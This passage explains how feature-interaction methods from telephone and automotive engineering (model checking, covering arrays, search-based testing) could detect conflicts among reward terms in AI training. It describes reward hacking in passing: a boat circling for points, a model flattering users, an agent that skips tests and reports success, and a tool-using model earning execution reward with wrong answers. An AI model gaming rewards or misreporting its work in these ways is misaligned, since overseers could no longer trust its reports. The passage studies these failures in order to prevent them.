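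A set of 12 terms would probably include some pairs that never score the same response, such as a term for code that passes its tests and a term for tact in condolence messages. These pairs can go at the bottom of the list but should stay on it, because both terms adjust the same model and a habit learned on one kind of prompt may appear on another. In telephone systems, by contrast, an engineer can safely ignore two features that are never active on the same call.

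A more serious gap is that the table lists only terms that conflict with each other. In the earlier example of frank and flattering answers, approval and warmth outweighed correctness only in combination. A developer looking only for conflicts would find no problem with that pair, since both terms favour flattery. The table should therefore also mark terms that reward the same behaviour, and the developer should check those terms together against any third term that opposes them.

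### Things that no term scores

A pairwise table covers only what the reward terms score. Developers also care about things they left out of the reward, perhaps because those things are hard to measure, and these may depend on the same budget. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission must lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, each state s of the world has L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U(s) and a constraint function C(s) both rise with each attribute, and C(s) must stay at or below zero. Once C(s) reaches zero, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The person gives a robot a reward that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the reward rises with each of those J. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise its reward as far as the constraint allows.

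Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the reward counts. This would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot how utility rises at first and then falls. Some invented starting values show why, if no attribute can go below zero:

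| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who compared the first two rows would conclude that the reward worked. Further training on the same reward would then erase the gain and leave the result worse than it was at the start.

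Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster, because that minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which utility must eventually fall below any given level. The first is that for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, the conclusion applies to every optimisation algorithm and every continuous reward that rises with the attributes it includes, so adjusting the weights of the included terms cannot prevent this. The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete reward that the robot pursues to the limit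 while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Compactness sounds exotic, but diminishing returns are enough to produce it, given some technical assumptions. The relevant quantity for each attribute is what they call its sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of budget:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommendation example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is about 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so rewarding the first two is sensible. Once all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point the designers should reward the other two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a reward which counts the most sensitive attributes improves matters for a while, as long as the robot wastes nothing, but the designers must revise the reward before the world has changed too much. They could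 also stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes at all, though this is hard without a list of them.

The assumptions fit language models only in part. Developers stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum, and an answer can't contain less than zero explanation, so the harm from many omissions is limited. Still, the first theorem points to a gap in the table, since none of its four terms scores an honest statement of doubt. Such a statement adds words, so the brevity term rewards the model for deleting it, and the user may like the answer better without it. A developer could add a row to the table for each valued thing that no term scores, and check which terms would score higher without it.

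### The price of a crash

An overlap in the table shows that two terms compete, but the weights determine which one wins. For the delivery robot, the weight w was the number of minutes a shortcut had to save for each close pass. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and co-authors proposed a similar check for self-driving cars, which is to calculate how much progress offsets a crash in a reward function and compare the result with human driving.

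A hypothetical reward gives a car 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 points per crash. A parked car scores zero, so a car that averages more than 100 kilometres between crashes outscores it. If human drivers in the area crash once every 500,000 kilometres, the reward ranks a car that crashes almost 5,000 times as often as they do above a car that stays parked. The designers would have to raise the penalty to 500,000 points to move the break-even point to the human rate, though someone who looked at the penalty by itself might well have thought that 100 was severe.

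The calculation covers how the reward ranks behaviour, not what the car will learn. Every crash still loses the car points, so a well-trained car might crash rarely despite the low penalty. The penalty matters most when driving more safely means making less progress, for instance when the car could slow down in fog. The designers also have to count all the points lost in a crash. If the crash ends the trip, the penalty includes the points the car would have earned on the remaining distance.

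The same calculation works for language-model rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each word subtracts 0.001. Cutting 200 words of working gains 0.2 points, so the cut raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 20 percentage points. There are no accident statistics to compare this with. Developers could instead ask teachers or users whether they would accept this trade, and may find that nobody on the development team would have agreed to it.

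If the reward is a weighted sum, the developer can also check for conflicts among three or more terms, which a pairwise table misses. In the flattery example, approval and warmth together add 0.24 points for the flattering answer, more than the 0.20 it loses on correctness. For each requirement, the developer can compare the points lost by violating it with the most that all the other terms together could add for the violation. If the loss is larger, no subset of those terms can make the violation raise the total reward. For 12 terms with one requirement each, this takes 12 comparisons instead of a search through 4,096 subsets.

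The hard part is estimating the maximum reward that the other terms could give. A developer can collect responses from the current model, score them on every term, and look for cases where a response that violates a requirement outscores one that meets it. This takes far less compute than a training run, whereas observing how the scores vary together during training requires doing the run first. But the sampled responses omit those that the model will learn only during training, so the estimated gains will tend to be too low. Finding a violation that already scores higher is good evidence of a problem, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety.

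## Checking combinations with formal methods

Unlike sampling a model's responses, formal methods can sometimes rule out a bad combination. An engineer describes a system in logic or mathematics, and a program either proves that every behaviour the description allows meets a requirement or finds one that does not. Calder and colleagues counted about four times as many feature interaction papers on formal methods as on techniques for handling interactions in a running network.

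### Requirements, behaviour or both

Formal methods for feature interaction differ in what the engineer has to write down, which may be the features' requirements, their behaviour or both.

If features are specified only by their requirements, an interaction between them is a logical contradiction. For example, call screening requires that A's line never connects to C, and forwarding requires that a call to B reaches C whenever B is busy. These requirements are consistent by themselves, since B might never be busy when A calls, but they contradict each other if A calls B while B is busy. A theorem prover can derive the contradiction without a description of how the exchange works, but the engineer has to supply the circumstance or have a program search for it.

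When specifying only behaviour, the engineer describes each feature as a state machine, which lists the situations the feature can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program combines the machines and looks for general signs of trouble, such as deadlock or non-determinism (one event with two possible outcomes). Call waiting and call forwarding on busy produce non-determinism because both respond to the second call. Screening and forwarding produce neither deadlock nor non-determinism. The exchange connects A to C, and nothing in the machines marks that connection as wrong.

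Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, ordered the machines by stacking the features on top of the basic telephone service. The top feature received each incoming message first and could pass it down, consume it, or act on it and send something else. This kind of order determines which feature responds, but a lower feature may never receive a message it needs. Braithwaite and Atlee also attached assertions to the machines, such as an assertion that a feature had acquired a piece of equipment. From these descriptions they could detect features that competed for equipment, altered each other's information or took over control of a call. They could also detect some violations of conditions that a feature was supposed to maintain.

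An engineer who writes down each feature's behaviour as a state machine, along with its requirement, can apply the standard definition of an interaction directly by combining the machines and checking the result against every requirement. A program called a model checker does the checking by exploring the states that the combined machine can reach.

### Screening and forwarding in a model checker

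A toy model of the call-screening case is small enough to check by hand. Its state records the stage of A's call, the call's destination, and whether B is busy. C is on A's screening list and is always free. B's line changes between busy and free only between A's calls. The transitions are:

| Stage | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Idle | A dials B or C, and the call moves to screening |
| Screening | The exchange refuses a call to a number on A's list and moves any other call to delivery |
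| Delivery | If the destination is free, the exchange connects the call. If the destination is B and B is busy, forwarding changes it to C and delivery continues |
| Connected or refused | A hangs up, and the stage returns to idle |

The engineer writes the requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some later moment". The requirements for screening and forwarding are:

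φ₁ = G ¬(connected ∧ destination = C)

φ₂ = G((delivery ∧ destination = B ∧ B busy) → F(connected ∧ destination = C))

To test φ₁, the checker starts from the idle states and lists every state that one transition can reach, then every state reachable from those, and so on. It keeps a record of the states it has visited so that it never explores one twice. With both features present there are 13 reachable states, and one of them violates φ₁. The checker then prints the path that led there, called a counterexample:

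| Event | Stage | Destination | B's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Idle | None | Busy |
| A dials B | Screening | B | Busy |
| B is not on A's list | Delivery | B | Busy |
| Forwarding acts | Delivery | C | Busy |
| C answers | Connected | C | Busy |

The checker also has to run on each feature alone. Without forwarding, the exchange refuses a call to B when B is busy. The model then has 12 reachable states, and none connects A to C. Without screening, φ₂ holds. Each feature therefore meets its requirement alone, but the combination fails φ₁, which is an interaction by the standard definition. If the engineer tries to repair the model by repeating the screening check after forwarding, φ₁ holds but the checker finds a counterexample to φ₂. The checker can show that both repairs leave someone's requirement unmet, but the engineer still has to choose between them.

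No single state can violate φ₂, because the required connection might still come later. For requirements like this, the checker looks for a loop that the system could repeat forever without meeting the requirement, or a dead end where the system stops before meeting it. A checker can catch two features that keep calling each other's busy lines this way, but only if the call is required to go through eventually.

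A published model with the same two features shows that what a check can find depends on what the engineer leaves out. Juarez Dominguez, Godard and Day (2004), in *Model Checking the Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) Architecture in SPIN*, used the model checker Spin on a model of a telephone architecture in which each call passes through a chain of feature boxes. To keep the model simple, they omitted the screening list and had the screening box block calls or let them through arbitrarily. This was enough for their purpose of checking the signalling, for instance that when one person hangs up, the signal eventually reaches the other. But a model without the list cannot reveal that A has reached someone on it.

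### A telephone server and seven car features

Most published experiments were small. Calder and colleagues named one exception: Holzmann and Smith's use of Spin to verify parts of the software in Lucent's PathStar access server, a commercial product that processed telephone calls. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes FeaVer, the system built for this work, and reports that it covered a significant part of the server's call-processing software. FeaVer kept a database of feature requirements with the latest result for each, and engineers could start new checks from a web browser. FeaVer reported a violation either as a chart of the messages exchanged or as a step-by-step trace through the server's source code.

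The trace matters because, as Calder and colleagues pointed out, a formal result concerns the model and has value only if engineers can relate it to the real system. A trace through the source code shows a programmer which lines to change. The database lets engineers repeat the checks when the software changes. A fault in a single feature can also violate a requirement in the database, so a violation does not always indicate an interaction.

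Cars need a somewhat different approach because their features affect one another through the vehicle's motion. In *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features*, Juarez Dominguez (2012) therefore defined interactions by the commands that features send to actuators, such as the throttle, brakes and steering. Two features interact if they send incompatible commands to one actuator or dangerous combinations of commands to different actuators. For example, increasing the throttle during a sharp turn could roll the car over. Experts must list the dangerous combinations, but nobody has to write a separate requirement for every feature.

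She modelled seven features, including cruise control, collision avoidance and a feature that gets out of the way of emergency vehicles. A program translated these models from Stateflow, a graphical design language, into the input language of the model checker SMV, which then analysed the features in pairs. Because a pair can conflict in many ways, a single counterexample doesn't help the designers much. Even a small, flawed air-conditioning controller that she used as an illustration could fail along 45 paths. Her method sorts such paths into groups and shows the designers one from each. A group can contain a single path or all the paths that end in the same state.

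In the case study, the counterexamples represented every interaction in the set of features. No road test could give such a strong result, but it applies to models that Juarez Dominguez wrote herself so that they would not be proprietary. A manufacturer's features would be larger, and the result would still depend on the experts' list of dangerous commands.

### Too many states

Model checking covers every reachable state, which makes it thorough but also means it soon runs out of memory. Juarez Dominguez and colleagues reported how many states Spin explored in their telephone model. In the simplest version, one caller could ring any of six people through a feature box that only passed signals along. They then added screening and forwarding, and let the caller make a second call.

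| Feature boxes | States with one call | States with two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-along only | 816 | 88,395 |
| With screening | 3,289 | about 1.38 million |
| With forwarding | 2,707 | about 1.03 million |
| With both | 8,871 | about 10.7 million |

With one call, each added feature multiplied the number of states by roughly three or four. When both features were present, allowing a second call multiplied the number of states by 1,200 and raised memory use from 2.4 to 680 megabytes. With no limit on calls, the model had infinitely many states, so Juarez Dominguez and colleagues stopped at two. They had not yet shown that a property that holds for two calls also holds for more.

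The check of call waiting ran out of memory before it finished, so it couldn't prove that the system was safe. It had already found a fault nobody knew about, though. If a subscriber hangs up while someone is on hold, call waiting should ring the subscriber back. If the ring arrived before the subscriber's phone had finished processing the hang-up, the line appeared busy and the callback failed.

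In *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, Calder and Miller (2006) checked pairs of telephone features and found that both the number of states and the number of cases to check grew explosively. They shrank the models, used symmetry to extend one result to equivalent cases, and wrote scripts to run the remaining checks. For example, if Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave all have the same features, a check with Alice calling Bob also covers Carol calling Dave.

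Even so, each check covers a network of fixed size. In *A generic approach for the automatic verification of featured, parameterised systems*, Miller and Calder asked when a result for a few telephones extends to any number of them. They replaced everyone outside the small group with one abstract participant whose behaviour covers anything they could do to the group. If the requirement holds with this participant present, it holds for a network of any size, as long as the outsiders have only "safe" features. A feature is safe if its form meets a rule that engineers can check without knowing the feature's purpose. Call screening and forwarding on busy are safe, but return when free is not, because it changes a telephone's behaviour in some cases when that telephone's own user has the feature and in others when the other party has it.

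The number of feature combinations is a separate problem, because each optional feature doubles the number of possible programs. Apel and colleagues avoided generating every program by putting all the features into a single one, where a true-or-false variable switches each feature's code on or off. The model checker does not fix the values of these variables in advance, so it can explore only once any behaviour that many combinations share. This was faster than checking the programs one by one when there were few or no interactions to find.

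### New features change old behaviour

The other lasting difficulty is that adding a feature can invalidate conclusions about the original service. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But if the description of the basic telephone service implies that every caller who reaches a busy line hears a busy tone, this stops being true when a subscriber buys call waiting, because the second caller now hears ringing. Logicians call such a change non-monotonic. Calder and colleagues considered this the crux of combining features, since a new feature nearly always requires a change to the original service.

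In Braithwaite and Atlee's stack, when the basic service finds that a line is busy, it signals that it is about to move to the state for failed calls. Call waiting, which sits higher in the stack, intercepts that signal and sends the call down another path. Engineers then have to redo any proof about busy lines that relied on the basic service alone.

One response is to forbid such changes. Klein and colleagues let a feature specify only behaviour that the existing description left open, so that everything already guaranteed stays true. This works only if the first description leaves open the behaviour that later features need to specify. If it guarantees a busy tone, call waiting cannot be added. They acknowledged that developers may have to go back to earlier design stages and make the base more general. Velthuijsen, whom Calder and colleagues credit with first stating the problem, proposed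 using logics in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. Most researchers kept ordinary logic and added special techniques to handle the problem.

Calder and colleagues singled out the technique in Hall (1998), *Feature Combination and Interaction Detection via Foreground/Background Models*. Hall separated the behaviour a feature is meant to provide, its foreground, from the ordinary behaviour around it, its background. Suppose one engineer describes a complete telephone with call waiting. The description has to include what happens to an unanswered call, which rings until the caller gives up. A second engineer describes a telephone with voice mail, which answers after five rings. A program that compares the two descriptions will report an interaction because they differ on unanswered calls. But call waiting is not meant to control how long a phone rings, so that behaviour is in its background,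 while answering after five rings is in the foreground of voice mail. The engineer can therefore dismiss the report. Call waiting and forwarding on busy, by contrast, both have the treatment of a busy line in their foreground, so the engineer cannot dismiss their conflict for the same reason.

Hall's models let a feature change the basic service and removed many false alarms, but they depend on an engineer separating foreground from background correctly. If the engineer puts something subscribers rely on in the background, the method will discard a real interaction.

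By the late 1990s, researchers were asking whether the formal approach was worth the effort. Calder (1998) began *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services?* by asking whether formal methods had failed or would fail. In their later review, Calder and colleagues judged that formal methods seemed promising but had not delivered any clear advance. Of the ten lines of work they listed that used both requirements and behaviour, only one did full model checking, and two had no automated reasoning. Most case studies were very limited and used known interactions. Finding a known interaction shows that a method works in principle, but is little help in estimating how many unknown ones it would miss, because the engineer may have built the model with the answer in mind.

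The review was more positive about what researchers learned from writing the models. Ambiguous or wrong assumptions often cause interactions, and several teams reported that they had to spell out things that had been unclear in order to write a formal description. A reward designer could get this benefit without running a checker.

### Rewards that a program can check

Applying these methods to rewards is again an inference from the telephone work. The methods are easiest to apply when the reward has a formal description. For instance, a designer can write the task "collect the parcel, then reach the office, and never pass close to a person" in temporal logic. A program can translate this formula into a small automaton that tracks events and records whether the robot has met or broken the requirement. The training reward then depends on the automaton's state.

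A reward machine is a more general version of this idea. It is a finite state machine that takes events as input and gives a reward on each transition, so the reward can depend on earlier events. In the boat race described earlier, the boat kept circling and hitting the same green blocks because every hit earned a reward. A reward machine could track which blocks the boat had hit and give a reward only for the first hit on each.

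The designer could check either version before training by combining the reward with a model of the game and searching for a loop that earns points without reaching the finish line. The original reward has such a loop. With the reward machine, the boat eventually runs out of new blocks, so no loop can keep earning points.

Reward terms can still interact when they are written in formal notation. If a robot earns one point for arriving on time and another for making no close pass, it may give up one point to make the other more likely. Giving the robot a single point only when it meets both requirements removes this trade-off, because its expected reward is then the probability of meeting both. But if an untrained robot never meets both, it earns no reward and the training algorithm has nothing to learn from. If no behaviour can meet both requirements, every policy scores zero, so the reward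 provides no basis for choosing between them.

For a small enough problem, a designer can calculate the policy with the highest expected reward instead of training one. The designer usually describes the problem as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state and the reward. Standard algorithms then find the best policy. The designer can also use this model to distinguish the kinds of conflict described earlier. If no policy meets both requirements, it is a true conflict. If some policy meets both but the highest-scoring policy does not, the problem is in the reward, and a different weight may fix it.

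The delivery robot is simple enough for this. Its reward was 10 points, minus one per minute and w per close pass. Suppose that every building has one route without close passes, taking 1 to 10 whole minutes, and another that also takes 1 to 10 minutes but has one, two or three close passes. That makes 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 possible buildings. Every one has a route that meets both requirements, so no conflict here is a true one. If the clean route takes a minutes and the other takes b minutes with c close passes, the robot chooses the second when

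a − b > wc.

Assuming that the robot takes the clean route when the scores are equal, counting the buildings gives:

| Weight w | Buildings where the robot passes close to someone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49 of 300 |
| 4 | 16 of 300 |
| 6 | 6 of 300 |
| 8 | 1 of 300 |
| 9 | 0 of 300 |

All these weights produce good behaviour in the original training building. The designers' choice of 4 fails in 16 other buildings, including the new one that caused trouble earlier, where the clean route took nine minutes and the shortcut three. This check would have identified that building before the robot entered it. It would also have shown that all but one of the failures involve a single close pass that saves at least five minutes.

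This is probably the most useful technique reward designers can take from model checking. It tests the reward in situations that training never included, and it requires almost no resources. However, the result is only as reliable as the model. The 300 don't include a building with three routes, and a trained robot may not follow the best policy for its reward.

State explosion also returns once the model becomes realistic. On a floor divided into 20 by 20 squares, one robot and three people can be arranged in 400⁴ ways, or about 26 billion. A language model that chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 pieces, which is far too many to check. A designer would have to check a much simpler model, perhaps one with a few kinds of prompt and a few kinds of answer, and would have no theorem like Miller and Calder's to extend the result to the real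 system.

Non-monotonicity is a bigger problem for reward terms than for telephone features. Call waiting mostly affects calls to a busy line, but a new reward term can change any behaviour that training can reach. This is because the algorithm maximises the new total, whether or not that preserves the behaviour the old total produced. A requirement that the model met before the term was added may therefore no longer hold, so the developer has to check it again.

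Hall's distinction between foreground and background behavior may help sort the results. Suppose a developer adds a term for warmth and finds that answers become friendlier but less accurate. A model trained only for correctness might have been curt, but no one wanted the correctness term to produce curtness, so curtness is background behavior and losing it is not an interaction. Accuracy is foreground behavior for the correctness term, so losing it does count as an interaction. The developer should record each term's foreground behavior before training, because afterward they may be tempted to classify an unwelcome result as background.

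### Rewards without a specification

The main objection to using formal methods here is that many important reward terms have no formal description. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. Like the learned components that Kästner and colleagues discussed, a reward model has no specification. A model checker needs a description of the behaviour and a statement of the requirement, and neither seems to be available for a reward model.

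The objection is correct about prediction, because a designer cannot search a learned reward model for loopholes the way a checker searches 13 states. A reward machine has the same problem if its events require judgement. "The boat hit a block" is easy to detect, but detecting "the answer flattered the user" may need another learned model, which also has no specification.

But an interaction is a failure of the trained policy to meet a requirement, and the requirement can concern behaviour without describing the reward. It can also be partial. Consider an AI agent that writes software and reports on its work. No formula captures good programming, but one can express that the agent must not report passing tests before a test run has passed:

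(¬report) W pass

W means that the left side must hold until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. A two-state automaton can check this on the agent's log without using the reward terms. If a term for finishing tasks and a term for short reports together lead the agent to skip the tests and claim success, the automaton will detect it. Apel and colleagues' e-mail study gives some reason to expect this to work, since they found interactions using requirements that each mentioned only one feature's concerns.

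Writing the formula also helps the developer see its gaps. An agent can satisfy the formula by passing the tests, editing the code and then reporting success, even though the test results no longer apply to the edited code. The developer would have to require the agent to pass the tests again after each edit. Most of du Bousquet's errors in the detection contest came from the stated properties, and here too the quality of the requirements may matter more than the power of the search.

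Some requirements on conversation are also precise enough to check automatically. A developer could require that a model not switch from a correct factual answer to a wrong one when the user objects without giving a reason. A program can test this thousands of times using questions with known answers. The test would catch one form of sycophancy but not excessive praise for a bad business idea.

A monitor doesn't give the developer the guarantee that made formal methods attractive. A model checker that finishes has checked every state of its model, but a monitor checks only the logs it receives. If 10,000 independent runs contain no violation, the developer can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for tasks like those in the runs. A new kind of task or another round of training could raise the rate.

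## Testing combinations by experiment

When a system is too complicated to model, an engineer can still test it by running it, but choosing which combinations of settings to run is difficult. Combinatorial testing selects a small number of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once.

### Covering every pair

Ten options that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But if a failure needs only two particular settings, such as A on and D off, any test with those two settings can reveal it. There are 45 pairs of options and four ways to set each pair, and six tests cover all 180 cases:

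| Test | Options switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

All the options are off in test 1, so every pair is off together there. Each option is on in three of the other five tests, and no two options have the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so any two options are on together in at least one test. Because the groups differ, each option in a pair is on in some test where the other is off. Testers call a table like this a covering array.

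The saving is larger for bigger systems. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. Covering every pair of values takes at least 100 tests, and one tool needed 180. Covering every set of four values might take 20,000, which is feasible only if a program generates the tests.

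Testing every pair of settings can still miss a failure that depends on three. In the table above, A and B are on together only in tests 2 and 3, and C is on in both, so the six tests would miss a failure that needs A and B on and C off. Covering every set of three settings takes about a dozen tests.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Kuhn and colleagues studied real bug reports to find out how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data management system and compared them with earlier studies of other software, including these:

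| Software | Failures that testing every pair would find | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | More than 70% | 6 |
| NASA spacecraft planner, planning flaws | More than 80% | Not studied |
| NASA spacecraft planner, engine and interface bugs | About half | Not studied |

No failure in any of the studies needed more than six conditions to trigger it. *Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, says the same limit has held across thousands of failure reports.

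Pairwise tests can miss serious failures. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) described an error in a recalled medical device that occurred only when a patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was in a particular state. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples from a version of the Linux kernel with more than 5,200 options. In one, the code fails to compile when three options are on, because two of them make the program use a function and the third removes that function's declaration. In the other, the program crashes only if two options are on and two others are off.

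Nguyen and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for such mismatches in the source code and ranks configurations by how many it finds. It put a faulty configuration among the first three to test in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for an older method that picks configurations unlike those already tested.

Many of the failures in these counts needed only one condition, so they were not interactions. The conditions are also often input values rather than features, although *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz, 2021) cites several studies in which most feature interactions involved two features. Rare combinations may be under-reported as well, since people can report only the failures they encounter. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions.

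Kuhn and colleagues also limited their argument to software whose variables take few values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A language model accepts arbitrary text, and its behaviour depends on a long training process. So there is little reason to expect the limit of six conditions to hold for reward terms.

### Searching for failures in a simulated car

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a covering array for a car would have to divide them into coarse categories. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a program to search for dangerous situations.

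They tested a partly self-driving system from the company IEE. It had four features: cruise control that follows the car ahead, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other obstacles. An integration component decided which feature's commands reached the brakes, throttle and steering. IEE's engineers had written two versions of its rules, both meant to resolve the conflicts they knew about.

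Each test ran in PreScan, a simulator that models the physics of driving. The search program chose the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian. It also chose the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and one of ten levels of fog. It began with a varied set of random tests, kept the most promising, and combined and altered them to produce new ones.

To decide which tests were promising, the program took each branch of the integration rules together with each safety requirement, and scored how close a test came to a failure:

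| Score | Situation |
|---|---|
| More than 2 | The test has not reached this branch of the rules |
| More than 1, up to 2 | It has reached the branch, but the integration component has not replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one |
| More than 0, up to 1 | The component has done so, but the car has not violated the requirement |
| 0 | The car has violated the requirement |

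For example, pedestrian protection is responsible for keeping the car from hitting pedestrians. A test makes progress if this feature orders hard braking but the component passes on a gentler command. Once that happens, the score falls as the car gets closer to the pedestrian. The search is "many-objective" because it treats every combination of branch and requirement as a separate goal. For each unmet goal, it keeps the test that comes closest, even if that test does badly on the others.

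Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared this score with two simpler ones. They ran each search for 12 hours and repeated it 20 times on each version of the system. The average numbers of interaction failures found were:

| What guided the search | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and closeness to a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, unsafe overrides and closeness to a violation | 5.9 | 7.2 |

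All three searches executed every branch of the integration rules, so full coverage was weak evidence that the rules were safe. Looking for unsafe overrides more than doubled the number of failures found, probably because it directed the search towards conflicts between features rather than faults within a single feature.

The researchers showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions, said they had not known about them, and suggested changes to the rules. The same team's follow-up, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (2020), reported that a program could repair the failures in two such systems in less than 16 hours.

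### Finding the features responsible

A crash with all four features running might come from a fault in just one of them. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues therefore repeated each failed test with only the feature meant to prevent that failure switched on. If the car hit the pedestrian with all four features running but not with pedestrian protection alone, they counted the crash as an interaction failure. This check applies the standard definition of a feature interaction to a single traffic situation and requires only one more simulation per failed test.

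The repeated test does not identify which other features contributed. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* gives a general rule for identifying them. A set of settings is a cause of a failure if at least one valid configuration has those settings, every valid configuration that has them fails, and dropping any one setting from the set would also include a valid configuration that does not fail.

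The paper's example is an e-mail program with optional signing and optional encryption by Caesar, AES or RSA. The effect to explain is that an attacker needs more than three months, on average, to decipher a message. Choosing AES is a cause, and so is choosing RSA. Having encryption on and Caesar off is also a cause, since that leaves only the two strong methods, so a cause can include the absence of a feature. Signing is not a cause, because a signed message may have no encryption or only the weak Caesar cipher.

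The same rule applies to the earlier example of frank and flattering answers. If the correctness term is always present, the flattering answer scores higher only when the sum includes both approval and warmth, so the cause is the pair of terms.

Confirming a cause this way requires a result for every valid configuration. That may be possible when a program can analyse many configurations at once, but testing every combination of ten optional reward terms would take 1,024 training runs. With fewer runs, a developer can still reject a suspected cause by finding one configuration that has the suspected settings but does not fail.

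### Training runs as tests

Combinatorial testing could also apply to rewards, though this is an inference from the software work. Each option would become a reward term that the developer can add to the base reward, and each test would become a training run followed by an evaluation. Six runs would then cover every pair of ten terms.

This plan can miss a harmful interaction between two reward terms if a third term offsets it. Suppose A is approval, B is warmth, and C is a new term for candour that gives the frank answer an extra 0.10 points. Correctness belongs to the base reward, and the other seven terms do not affect the choice. With approval and warmth present, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, but adding candour puts the frank answer ahead. Since the six tests never include A and B without C, the model gives the frank answer in all of them. If the developer later removed the candour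 term, the model would start to flatter users.

Another difference is that a telephone company has to support many combinations of features, while an AI developer usually releases a model trained on one reward. A covering array may therefore be more useful to the developer for choosing the situations in which to test that model. The ten options could be properties of a prompt, such as whether the user says something false, is upset, wants a short answer or writes in a second language. Six kinds of prompt would cover every pair of properties, and testing them requires no further training.

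NIST also describes combinatorial coverage, the share of possible combinations that a test set or data set contains. A developer could use it to find combinations missing from the training prompts.

### Four training runs for a tool-using model

In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed by experiment that the effect of one reward term can depend strongly on another. They trained a language model to answer queries by calling software tools. For instance, to give the weather at the destination of a user's next flight, the model must look up the flight and then use the result to look up the weather.

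Their full reward had four terms:

- **Format:** the model writes its tool calls in a form that a program can read.
- **Parsing:** the calls use tools that exist, with the right parameters and types of data.
- **Execution:** every call runs without an error.
- **Answer:** the final answer is correct.

Before scaling, the answer term was worth up to 5 points, the parsing term up to 3, and the others up to 1 each. Kulkarni and colleagues weighted the answer term heavily because, with lower weights, the model had learned to make valid calls without getting the answer right.

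They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on four versions of the reward. All four versions included format and answer. The model then answered 766 new queries, which needed between zero and six calls and involved tools it had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly:

| Terms added to format and answer | All queries | One call | Two calls | Six calls |
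|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.15 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Execution | 63.58 | 87.29 | 12.63 | 0 |
| Parsing | 71.28 | 95.21 | 14.74 | 0 |
| Both | 98.57 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 90 |

Adding the execution term without the parsing term lowered overall accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues read the training logs and found that the model had sent most queries to a few tools that reliably ran, so it earned the execution reward while giving wrong answers. They concluded that the execution term helps only if the parsing term also teaches the model to distinguish between tools. This explanation fits the logs, but they did not test it with a separate experiment.

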